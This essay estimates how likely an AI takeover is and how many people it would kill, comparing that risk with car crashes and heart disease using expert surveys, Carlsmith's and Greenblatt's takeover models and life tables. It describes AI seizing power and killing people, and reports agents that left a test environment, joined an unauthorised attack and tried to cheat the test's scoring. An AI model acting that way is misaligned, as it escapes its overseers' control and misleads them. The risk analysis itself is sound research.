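The longest series of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. Respondents estimate when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table takes the number of respondents from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* and the dates from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest survey.

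| Survey | Respondents | Year by which the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The date moved most between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. But AI Impacts also began inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two in 2023, according to the *FAQ* on its methods, so some of the change may come from asking different people. The next survey again drew on six venues, and the date still moved five years closer.

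AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. It invited 19,874 researchers, and about 10% responded. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, warns that surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

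The wording of the question affects the answers more than either bias does. In the 2024 survey, the 50% date for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but the date for when it would be possible to automate every occupation was 2098, 56 years later. The gap was 69 years in the 2023 survey, reported in Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. It is hard to see how machines could do every task for half a century before they could do every job, and nobody has fully explained the difference. Someone who is 20 now would be 36 at the earlier date in the 2024 survey and 92 at the later one.

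A 50% date also doesn't show the chance in the early years, which matter most to people who are already old. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the researchers surveyed in 2023 put the chance at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

The median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel predicted that by 2040 AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century", according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Portfolio reports that the median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies, and that the public expected less than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. The 2040 prediction is little help in estimating when AI will be capable of a takeover, because electricity might also have qualified as a technology of the century.

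Some researchers think that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 survey by the publication Cybernews, which defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of 103 researchers, 22% said that AGI existed, another 24% expected it within two years, and 52% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but the results show that a predicted arrival date means little unless the forecast also defines AGI.

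### How likely such AI is to take over

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to break the danger into steps. His 2021 *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* gives the probability of each step happening by 2070, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its own strategic position | 65% |
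| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. In the formula above, Carlsmith's arrival probability *a* is 65%, and his takeover probability *t* is the product of the next four rows, about 8%. His final row covers how bad it would be for humanity to lose power, but not how many people would die.

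In 2022, Carlsmith raised his total from 5% to more than 10%. Because the chain has so many steps, small changes to each can greatly change the result. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps raises the original 5% to 12%. One reviewer of the report thought the true figure was much lower, largely because they expected people to correct power-seeking systems more easily than Carlsmith assumed.

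The philosopher Toby Ord reached a similar figure with fewer steps in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century at 1 in 10. He has explained this as a 50% chance that AI more intelligent than humanity arrives, multiplied by a 20% chance that people then lose control of their future. His takeover probability is more than twice Carlsmith's original estimate, though Carlsmith's covered half as many years.

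Both estimates rest on judgements about events with no precedent. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff instead looks at groups of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble, and measures how often they ended in extinction or a loss of control. One group is the spread of humans and other invasive mammals, which wiped out between 0% and 67% of the species in the records he uses. Another is inventions that people once feared, none of which has caused human extinction.

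Depending on how he combines the groups, he estimates a chance of extinction from AI by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, and that AI would control 5% to 60% of humanity's resources. The extinction range is too wide to settle how likely extinction is, and critics object that either side can pick the comparison it likes. The high estimates come from assuming that AI will be to people as people were to mammoths, so readers who accept that comparison have far more reason to worry than those who think AI will be like earlier inventions. The estimates also suggest that AI could gain a great deal of control without killing everyone.

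### What the surveys asked

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and a 12% chance that it would kill at least a tenth of humanity. The median superforecaster gave 0.38% and 2.1%. Most of the gap remained after the two groups spent months exchanging arguments.

If the experts are right, a person's risk of being killed by AI is at least 3.9%, based on a 3% chance that everyone dies and a further 9% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people. The superforecasters' answers give at least 0.55%. These figures apply to someone who would otherwise live until 2100, so they are too high for anyone who is already middle-aged. All the answers predate the release of ChatGPT.

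AI Impacts asks researchers how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this wording and gives the 2023 results as a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In the December 2024 survey, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

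The median answer of 10% to this question can't be read as a person's risk of death, because people could survive disempowerment. The general version of the question also sets no deadline, so some respondents may have been thinking of the next century. The survey doesn't show how much of the 10% to exclude for these reasons. If half was for outcomes that people survive, and a third of the rest was for events after everyone now alive has died, the risk to someone living today would be about 3%.

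A researcher who gives a high answer may still worry more about other risks than about extinction. In the same survey, 46% were substantially or extremely concerned about a powerful AI system with badly set goals over the next 30 years, compared with 83% for AI making false information easier to spread. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

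Estimates are much higher when the threshold for harm is lower. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked experts in late 2025 to rate whichever of 24 risks fell within their own field. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI misalignment by 2030 at about 17% if companies and governments took no extra precautions, and 9% if they took cost-effective ones.

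The personal risk is far lower, because that survey counted a million deaths or a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe. If every such catastrophe killed exactly a million people, a 17% chance of one would give each person a risk of death of about 1 in 49,000. Saeri and colleagues note that tournament forecasters gave only a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, with a threshold of 800 million deaths.

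Estimates also depend on who is asked. In February 2026, 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%. People who think AI is likely to destroy humanity have more reason to attend such events, so neither group is a fair sample of informed opinion. The 1,580 researchers are a fairer sample, though most of them have never studied how an AI takeover might happen.

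### The different questions behind p(doom)

*p(doom)* is an informal name for someone's probability that AI leads to disaster, but people use it for different disasters. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, cites two well-known estimates. Hinton gives a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within three decades. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a 25% chance of the future going "really, really badly", which would not necessarily kill anyone.

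A person's p(doom) can depend on how they define doom. In a comment on *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, a 2023 forum discussion, Matthew Barnett put his p(doom) in single digits if doom meant that AI suddenly took over and then quickly killed everyone. His figure was higher if doom meant extinction or disempowerment from any cause, especially over very long periods.

Christiano made the same point about his own views in 2023, when he published a set of guesses about what would happen after people built AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete:

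| Outcome | Christiano's guess |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most people die within ten years because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most people die within ten years for other reasons, such as war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years, including by takeover or extinction | 46% |

A newspaper could report any of these figures, or the 20% total for most people dying, as his p(doom). *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, a blog post from the same year, listed him at 10–20%. The 11% is the relevant figure for a ranking of causes of death, because the 9% would count under war or human-caused pandemics, even if AI had helped to bring them about.

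Christiano warned that his numbers changed from day to day and that readers should treat them as having half a significant figure. He also thought the probability of a takeover would be about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it. Someone who estimates 50% rather than his 22% could therefore disagree with him partly about how hard companies and governments will try.

### Why a takeover might kill people or spare them

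Christiano's guesses imply that about half of takeovers would kill most people within ten years. He said that his probability of most people dying was close to the share of people he expected to die on average, so his *s* is roughly 50%. Ryan Greenblatt reached the same figure through a longer argument in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025). Both stress that they are guessing.

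Greenblatt thinks people could die for three main reasons. An AI might kill large numbers of people during a takeover to remove opposition or make it easier to hold on to power. A weaker AI might therefore kill more people than an overwhelmingly powerful one, which could safely leave them alone. Several rogue systems might also kill people in failed takeover attempts along the way, for instance by releasing a virus.

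After a takeover, people could die as a side effect of industry. AI systems that built factories and power plants as fast as possible might heat the planet until the oceans boiled, or take the Earth apart for materials. Greenblatt thinks it less likely that a system would want to harm people, though training that involves humans so heavily could leave it with strange goals concerning them.

The main reason to expect survivors is that the AI would lose very little by sparing people. Greenblatt estimates that keeping everyone alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. If the AI expected to spread into space and use resources there for billions of years, that delay might reduce what it eventually had by less than a billionth. Even very slight concern for people could then be enough for the AI to spare them.

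Training might leave an AI with some concern for people. If it doesn't, the AI might still spare them to trade with someone who cares about them, such as an alien civilisation it expects to meet. Some theorists think it could also make implicit bargains with agents it never meets, by reasoning about what they would do in return.

An AI system that cared only slightly about people could keep them alive in shelters while destroying the natural environment. Slight concern would not protect anyone if killing people made a takeover much more likely to succeed, because sparing them would then set the AI back far more than a short delay would.

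Greenblatt puts rough numbers on each part of this:

- He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight reason to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that this is too little to save them from industrial expansion, for example because rival systems are racing one another. That leaves about a 70% chance that a slight reason exists and is enough.
- Allowing for a stronger concern in some cases, he estimates a 25% chance that industry kills a large share of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.
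- A desire to harm people adds an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction.
- If industry does not cause extinction, the takeover itself kills about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

Overall, he estimates a 25% chance that an AI takeover causes extinction. In the other 75% of takeovers, about 35% of people die on average, which adds 26 percentage points to the expected death toll. An AI takeover would therefore kill about half of everyone alive in expectation.

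His definition of death also includes cases where AI changes people's minds so much, without their consent, that they effectively become different people. He considers these outcomes unlikely, so leaving them out would probably lower his 50% estimate only a little.

### The case for near-total death

Yudkowsky and Soares would put the share of people killed close to 100%. Their argument starts with how developers make AI. Clearer Thinking's podcast interview with Soares, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), discusses how developers grow these systems through training instead of crafting them, and the alien drives that may result. If a superintelligent system got its goals from training more or less by accident, very few of the possible goals would be best achieved in a world full of living people. People would use up resources and might build a rival superintelligence.

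On this view, people would also have no chance of winning. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a critical review of their book, says they consider the outcome about as obvious as a human losing to Stockfish, a leading chess program.

Greenblatt finds it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, because he thinks the AI would probably care at least slightly about people. One reader replied that the chance of this was at most 10–15%. The reader argued that developers good enough at alignment to instil real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover, and that an AI with a distorted version of that concern might satisfy it with crude simulations of people offering constant praise. If that reader is right, *s* is at least 85%.

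This is a serious objection. Today's chatbots usually behave as though they care about people, but a takeover would happen only if that behaviour had failed in some important way, so it is weak evidence about what would follow. The objection doesn't show that the AI would have no concern for people, though. Developers could fail to make AI obedient and still leave it with some reluctance to kill. The available evidence isn't good enough to distinguish well between 50% and 90%.

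The choice between 25% and 90% makes a big difference to a ranking of causes of death, though Greenblatt thinks it should make little difference to what people do about AI, since a takeover would be terrible in either case. The table multiplies both shares by three estimates of the chance of a takeover. The lowest, from the critical review, is a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. The middle one is the bottom of Carlsmith's revised range.

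| Chance of takeover | Personal risk if 25% die | If 50% die | If 90% die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% (critical review) | 0.65% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| 10% (Carlsmith, by 2070) | 2.5% | 5% | 9% |
| 22% (Christiano) | 5.5% | 11% | 20% |

The three estimates cover different periods, so the rows are only roughly comparable, and the figures should be lower for people likely to die of something else first. But even the lowest row, assuming 50% of people are killed, gives a risk about equal to the minimum estimate of a 20-year-old American's chance of dying in an accident over the next 30 years. Someone who rejects almost all of the book's argument could therefore still rank rogue AI near the top of a young person's list of likely causes of death, if the danger falls within those 30 years.

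### What today's systems can do

Nobody is known to have died because of rogue AI. People have died in crashes involving self-driving software, and families have blamed chatbots for suicides, but people could still correct those systems or turn them off. The absence of deaths so far is weak evidence about a takeover, because even someone certain that superintelligent AI would kill everyone would expect it to have killed nobody before it existed.

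The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged current AI systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. According to Axios, they would first need to get much better at several things, including planning on their own over long periods, hiding what they do, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

The report came out in February 2026. AI companies have since disclosed several cases of agents acting without authorisation, including one in July when about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test would score them so that they could cheat.

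That is far from wanting to rule the world, but a takeover would not have to begin with that ambition. The attack shows that agents can leave a supposedly isolated environment and cooperate on something nobody asked them to do. Anyone who had assumed that developers could easily contain their systems should therefore raise their estimate of *t*. The attack is weaker evidence about whether AI could defeat a determined human response, since people regained control.

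In September, Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). His 2023 guesses may therefore be out of date, particularly about when the danger begins.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can dispute any step in the argument, including when dangerous AI will arrive. Brooks doubts that anyone could soon build and deploy machines capable of wiping out humanity. If he's right, many people now alive will die of ordinary causes before a takeover is possible.

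The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* mainly disputes how likely an AI takeover is. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming independent actors, and rejects treating AI as a separate species. It argues that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that doing so will not require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

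The comparison with electricity is strongest where businesses and governments adopt AI gradually and have time to find its faults. A company that loses money because its AI agent ignores instructions has a good reason to fix the agent or stop using it. The comparison is weaker if AI speeds up its own development, as electricity never did, because faults could then become dangerous faster than people could find them.

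Researchers seem to take that possibility seriously. In the Cybernews survey, 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and only 8% said it was not plausible at all. "Major risk" is vague, and 103 respondents are too few to represent the field. Still, 49% expected AI's long-term effects to be fairly or very good, compared with 29% who expected them to be somewhat or extremely bad.

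Those answers are compatible. A researcher who gives AI a 90% chance of going well and a 5% chance of killing half of humanity is an optimist by most standards, but her estimate implies that each person has a 2.5% chance of being killed by AI. That is nearly twice the minimum estimate of a 20-year-old American's risk of dying in an accident over 30 years.

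## Published comparisons of AI with everyday causes of death

Since at least 2016, writers have compared AI, or catastrophes in general, with car crashes and disease as causes of death. Most gave enough detail for readers to repeat the calculations. Their results differ widely, mainly because they counted different events over different periods.

### Extinction and car crashes

In April 2016, The Atlantic reported that a typical person's risk of being killed by human extinction was more than five times their risk of being killed in a car crash. The claim came from *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), a report by the Global Priorities Project and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The report covered AI along with nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers.

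Geier (2016), in *Don’t Worry About Car Crashes, You’re Just Going to Die*, gave the inputs. An American had a 1 in 9,395 chance of dying in a crash each year, or 1 in 120 over a lifetime. The yearly chance of human extinction was 0.1%, which compounds to 9.5% over a century. Dividing one yearly figure by the other makes extinction about nine times as likely to kill someone as a crash, so "more than five times" was cautious. (Geier converted 1 in 120 to 1.2%, but it is 0.83%.)

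The arithmetic was sound, but nobody had estimated the 0.1%. It was an assumption in the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change. The review treated future people as equally important, but gave less weight to harm in the distant future because humanity might die out before then. It assumed a 0.1% chance of this each year. Without such a number, the calculated value of protecting all future generations could be infinite. The assumption would be a strange forecast, because it would give humanity less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years, about as long as people have farmed.

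*Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (Sandman, 2016) traces how the assumption came to be presented as an estimate. The report's main text said the Stern Review had "suggested" a 0.1% chance, which was accurate but misleading. A full-page pull quote called it an "estimate", and The Atlantic based its article on the pull quote. After a critic explained the mistake on Tumblr, the Global Priorities Project published a correction with a link to the critique and got The Atlantic to change its text. The magazine's note about the change then gave the figure as a .01 chance, ten times too high.

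In *The end is nigh!*, Cook (2016) thought the episode reflected badly on the whole study of existential risk. Sandman was more forgiving, because the report's main point was that unlikely catastrophes deserve precautions, just as car crashes do. He also gave an earlier example of the same mistake. In 2004, a US government health economist put assumed values into a program for modelling influenza, and the media reported the result, 2 to 7.4 million deaths, as a prediction.

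According to Sandman, only two events have ever killed at least a tenth of humanity, and both were pandemics. If both happened within the past 2,000 years, the yearly chance of such an event was about 0.1%, which happens to match the Stern Review's assumption. But most people survived these pandemics. If each killed a tenth of humanity, the average yearly risk of dying in one was 0.01%, about the same as an American's risk of dying in a car crash. If each killed 30%, the risk was about three times as high. It is therefore reasonable to argue that catastrophes are as dangerous as cars, but two ancient or medieval pandemics are not evidence about the risk from AI.

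The statistician Salil Mehta (2016) criticizes the original comparison for a different reason in *Atrocious Math Mars Atlantic “Mass Extinction” Article*. He points out that the average American has only 43 years left to live and the average Indian 37, so a century of extinction risk shouldn't be compared with a lifetime of driving. He is right that the 9.5% covers too long a period, but using 43 years for both dangers gives 4.2% for extinction and 0.46% for crashes, so extinction is still about nine times as likely.

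Mehta also cuts the extinction risk by two-thirds because he thinks a rare event becomes more likely as the century goes on. This could be right for AI, since a system capable of a takeover may not exist for years, but it would be wrong for a danger with a constant yearly probability.

### A 1 in 6 chance of catastrophe

Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of the Australian parliament, made a similar comparison using a number that its author intended as an estimate. The publisher's description of Leigh's *What’s the Worst That Could Happen?* (2024; first published 2021) puts a typical American's odds of dying in a catastrophe at 1 in 6. That is 15 times the odds of dying in a car crash and 31 times the odds of being murdered. The implied lifetime risks are about 1 in 90 for a crash and 1 in 186 for murder.

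Toby Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, reviewed Ord's book in Australian Book Review (*Meeting the challenge of Global Extinction*, 2022). He called Ord's figures for the separate dangers "knowledgeable guesstimates" and asked how they added up to 1 in 6. Nearly all of the total comes from four dangers: 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers from human activity, and 1 in 50 for other dangers of human origin. The chance of avoiding all four is 0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98, or 82%. That leaves an 18% chance of at least one, which is close to 1 in 6.

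Leigh also compares the risk of a catastrophe over a century with the risk of dying in a crash over a lifetime, but this mismatch makes only a modest difference. If the risk of a catastrophe is the same every year, a newborn who lives to 79 has about a 13% chance of experiencing one. That is 12 times the risk of dying in a crash, rather than 15 times.

A bigger problem is that people could survive an existential catastrophe as Ord defines it. Leigh treats the 1 in 6 as a probability of extinction. He calls it the chance of a "species-ending event" in the Lowy Institute's *What's the worst that could happen?*, and he does the same in the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (May 2026), where he defines extinction as "No survivors, no recovery, no second act". This overstates the risk of death if many people would live through an AI takeover. But Ord's total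 leaves out wars and pandemics that could kill billions without ruining humanity's long-term future, so it may understate the risk of dying in some kind of catastrophe.

The estimated risk of dying from AI alone is still higher than that of dying in a car crash, though the gap is smaller. If Ord's 1 in 10 risk is spread evenly over the century, the average American has a 4.4% chance of living to see an AI catastrophe. If half of humanity died in it, the personal risk would be 2.2%, about five times the risk of dying in a crash over the same 43 years. The gap should be wider in Australia, where the roads are much safer, but the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia uses the same factor of 15 for Australians in its notice of Leigh (2021).

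### A young man's next 30 years

In a 2022 forum post, a 23-year-old man in the UK estimated what was most likely to kill him within 30 years. He took the probability of AGI arriving in each year from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and multiplied it by 7.9%, the chance of existential catastrophe he took from Carlsmith's report. The results added up to a 3.7% risk from AI by 2052, which implies a 47% chance that AGI arrives by then. He used British life tables to estimate a 5.3% risk of dying from anything else.

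His headline figure was 41%, which is 3.7% divided by the sum of the two risks. It means that if he dies within 30 years, there is a 41% chance that AI is the cause. Reading it as his overall chance of being killed by AI in that period would overstate the risk by a factor of about 11.

*AGI Is Probably What Will Kill You*, an essay by the software company AE Studio, contains a worse mistake of this kind. It compares AI's roughly 30% share of the risk of a global catastrophe by 2100 with the just over 1% of actual deaths caused by road accidents. But the 30% applies only if a catastrophe happens. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, the chance of one caused by AI is 3%. The essay also suggests that AI could be 1,000 times as likely as a bad driver to kill the reader, but an American's lifetime risk of dying in a crash is about 1%, and 1,000 times that is 1,000%.

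The forum post avoids both errors because it uses the same person and the same 30 years for every risk. Its author did not have British figures for individual causes of death, but he reasoned that none accounts for more than a quarter of the total. The risk from the largest cause would therefore be at most 1.3%, about a third of the risk from AI.

However, he treated every existential catastrophe as death. One commenter pointed out that Carlsmith was mainly concerned with humanity losing power. If half of people survived, the risk from AI would fall to about 1.9%, which is still above 1.3%, so AI's rank would not change.

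The comparison leaves out other catastrophes, which could change the result. Another commenter assumed a 0.39% yearly chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia, and a 50% chance that a British person would die in it. Over 30 years, that gives a risk of about 5.5%, slightly more than all the causes in the life table combined. Nuclear war would then be the young man's most likely cause of death, and AI would account for about 26% of his risk of dying young instead of 41%. The original poster was surprised and added a warning to the post. He said he had been thinking about the chance that nuclear war causes extinction, which is estimated to be much lower than the chance that it kills many people.

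The commenter's estimate of the nuclear risk is somewhat high. If a war between Russia and NATO accounts for a quarter of the nuclear danger and would kill half of British people, the median expert forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey implies a risk of only about 0.9%, which again makes AI the most likely cause of death for a young British man. The ranking therefore depends on the estimate for nuclear war as well as the one for AI.

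Some commenters also objected to comparing a guess about AI with a life table. Others thought the post was too cautious. One argued that AI might already be a leading danger to American students over a single year. Suicide and vehicle accidents each kill about 1 in 6,000 of them annually. For a student who thinks AGI would have a 10% chance of killing them soon after it arrived, AGI would be a greater risk than each of those causes if its chance of arriving within the year were above 1 in 600.

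### How much the date matters

In 2023, another forum user wrote a simulation that followed people born in different years and drew a random date for AGI each time. Under his assumptions, an American born in 2001 had a 35% chance of dying because of AGI and a 10% chance of dying before it arrived. Among simulated Americans born that year who lived until AGI arrived, 39% died because of it.

He then tried assumptions that he considered more conventional, and the risk fell to between 1% and 4% for most people. The first version used Metaculus forecasts, which gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. The second version tripled the wait, which moved that date to 2056, and assumed a 15% chance that AGI would kill everyone if it arrived in 2023, falling steadily to 1% by 2060.

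A later date therefore lowers the risk because more people die of something else first and developers have longer to make AI safe. In the conventional version, AGI would have about a 6.7% chance of killing everyone if it arrived in 2034 and 1.3% if it arrived in 2056. This assumes people use the extra time well.

At a 35% risk, AI would be a young American's most likely cause of death over a lifetime. At 1% to 4%, it would be far less likely than heart disease or cancer, and at most about as likely as stroke. The simulation also assumes that a disaster would leave no survivors. If the disaster killed half of humanity, the 35% would fall to about 18%, roughly the same as heart disease.

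An exchange from 2026 shows even more clearly how much depends on timing. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, Jeff Kaufman (2026), who works on an early-warning system for engineered pandemics, explained why his family had given away 81% of its income the year before and made some predictions for 2028. He put about a 10% chance on things going so badly that he would not be there to write another post and his readers would not be there to read it. He told them not to put much weight on the number.

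One reader thought the 10% estimate was much too high and put the risk of dying in a global catastrophe by mid-2028 at less than 1%. The reader also pointed out that a 40-year-old American man has a 99.3% chance of surviving two years at ordinary death rates, so a 10% risk from AI would make up about 93% of his risk of dying in that time. Kaufman agreed that this implication was worth taking seriously. He thought AI's share was even higher for him, because he takes no drugs and doesn't drive much.

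The two then compared when they expected the danger to arrive. Kaufman thought the total risk by 2040 was about 25%. The reader wasn't sure whether it was nearer 10% or 70%, but thought only a hundredth of the total would come by mid-2028. The table applies the reader's timing to Kaufman's 25%.

| Risk of death by | Kaufman's timing | The reader's timing |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | 10% | 0.25% |
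| 2030 | 20% | 1.25% |
| 2032 | 22% | 5% |
| 2035 | 24% | 15% |
| 2040 | 25% | 25% |

Two people could therefore agree exactly on the risk by 2040 and still differ by a factor of 40 on the risk over the next two years. Kaufman expects most of the risk to come early because society would have had little time to build defences.

Under the reader's forecast, a total AI risk of 10% to 70% by 2040 gives 0.1% to 0.7% by mid-2028. Accidents are the leading ordinary cause of death for a 40-year-old American over two years, at about 0.1%. Even the less worried person in this argument therefore put AI at least level with every other single cause of death.

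Kaufman's 10% covers more than rogue AI. He expects engineered pandemics to account for much of the early danger, and he also mentions drones, toxins and a breakdown of the food supply. If people used AI to cause those disasters deliberately, the deaths would belong under human-caused pandemics or war. The 10% is therefore best read as an upper limit on his estimate for rogue AI.

### How high the risk would have to be

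The estimates vary widely, so it helps to calculate how dangerous AI would have to be to overtake other causes of death.

Heart disease killed 9.5 million people in 2023, about 0.12% of the world's population. An event that killed everyone would cause as many deaths per year on average if it had a 0.12% chance of happening each year, or about 3.5% over 30 years. The yearly chance would have to be 0.24% for an event that killed half of humanity, and 1.2% for one that killed a tenth. An event that killed everyone would match the 61 million deaths from all causes in 2023 if its yearly chance were about 0.75%.

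These thresholds are averages over everyone alive, so they fit few individuals well. A 20-year-old American has a 0.07% chance of dying from ordinary causes in the next year, so a 0.12% risk from AI would be greater than the risk from all of those causes combined. A 70-year-old has a 0.40% chance of dying of heart disease alone, more than three times that hypothetical AI risk.

The world average is also misleading about a 20-year-old's lifetime risk. A danger that killed 0.12% of people every year would eventually kill about 7% of today's 20-year-old Americans, while heart disease would kill about 20%. Heart disease's current toll is held down because most people in the world are still too young to be at much risk from it. To match heart disease over a 20-year-old's lifetime, the risk of being killed by AI would have to be about 0.33% every year.

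The next table gives the thresholds for Americans, using 2024 death rates. It assumes that any AI catastrophe comes at the start of the period. If AI kills a share *A* of people immediately, other causes can kill only the remaining 1 − *A*. If a cause would otherwise have killed a share *c* over the period, AI overtakes it when *A* is greater than *c* × (1 − *A*), which means

*A* > *c* ÷ (1 + *c*)

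For a small risk, the threshold is almost the same as *c*. For heart disease over a lifetime, *c* is 22% and the threshold is 18%. For all other causes together over a lifetime, *c* is 100% and the threshold is 50%.

| Age now | Risk of being killed by AI needed to pass | 2 years | 10 years | 30 years | Rest of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Largest single cause | 0.07% | 0.4% | 1.3% or more | 18% |
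| | All other causes together | 0.15% | 0.9% | 4.9% | 50% |
| 40 | Largest single cause | 0.1% | 0.5% | 4% | 18% |
| | All other causes together | 0.45% | 2.7% | 16% | 50% |
| 70 | Largest single cause | 0.8% | 5% | 18% | 18% |
| | All other causes together | 3.6% | 20% | 49% | 50% |

For a 20-year-old, the risk needed to make AI the most likely cause of death over a lifetime is about 14 times the risk needed over the next 30 years. For a 70-year-old, the two risks are the same, because hardly anyone that age will live another 30 years.

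All these figures are probabilities of being killed. If a takeover would kill half of humanity, the probability of a takeover has to be twice the figure given. In that case, AI would be a 20-year-old's most likely cause of death over the next 30 years if a takeover had about a 2.6% chance of happening soon. For AI to be their most likely cause of death over a lifetime, that chance would have to be 36%.

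This makes Christiano's claim in Toronto stronger than it may sound, because he was talking about how people will eventually die. In 2023 he gave an 11% chance that most people would die because of an AI takeover, which is more than enough to put AI first for a young person over the next 30 years if the takeover comes within that time. Over a lifetime, the same estimate would leave heart disease at about 20% and cancer at about 18%, both well ahead of AI. For his claim to hold against causes grouped this broadly, his estimate must have risen considerably since 2023, unless he expects cures to make these diseases much less deadly.

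The lifetime thresholds also rise if the catastrophe comes later, because other causes have more time to kill people first. A catastrophe 30 years from now that killed everyone still alive would need a 19% chance of happening to overtake heart disease for a 20-year-old and 22% for a 40-year-old. It would not overtake heart disease for a 70-year-old even if it were certain, because only 2.7% of people that age live to 100. If it came in 20 years, when a third of today's 70-year-olds would still be alive, it would need a 54% chance.

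### The same estimate at different ages

Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI takeover in the next 30 years, equally likely in each year, and that it would kill half of humanity. Someone who would otherwise survive those 30 years would have a 5% chance of being killed by AI. The table gives the chance for people who may die of something else first.

| Age now | 2 years | 10 years | 30 years | Rest of life |
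|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3%, more than all other causes together | 1.7%, more than all other causes together | 4.9%, first and almost level with all other causes together | 4.9%, far behind heart disease |
| 40 | 0.3%, first | 1.6%, first | 4.6%, about level with cancer and heart disease | 4.6%, far behind heart disease |
| 70 | 0.3%, behind heart disease | 1.5%, behind heart disease | 2.7%, far behind heart disease | 2.7%, far behind heart disease |

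If this estimate is right, AI is the most likely cause of death before 50 for a 20-year-old. Over her whole life, she is still about four times as likely to die of heart disease as of AI, because she will probably live past 50 and nearly all of her risk of heart disease comes after that.

If the whole 5% risk fell within the next two years, AI would be a greater danger over that time than all other causes of death together, even for a 70-year-old. Over the next ten years, it would be about as great a danger as heart disease for the same person. If the whole risk fell 30 years from now, someone aged 70 today would have less than a 0.2% chance of being killed by AI, while someone aged 20 today would have about a 4.7% chance.

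## How medical progress from AI would change the ranking

If AI speeds up medical research, fewer people will die of disease and old age. Since everybody dies of something, accidents and catastrophes will then account for a larger share of deaths. Rogue AI could therefore move up the ranking without becoming any more dangerous. People who compare AI with heart disease usually overlook this because they assume that heart disease will stay as deadly as it is now.

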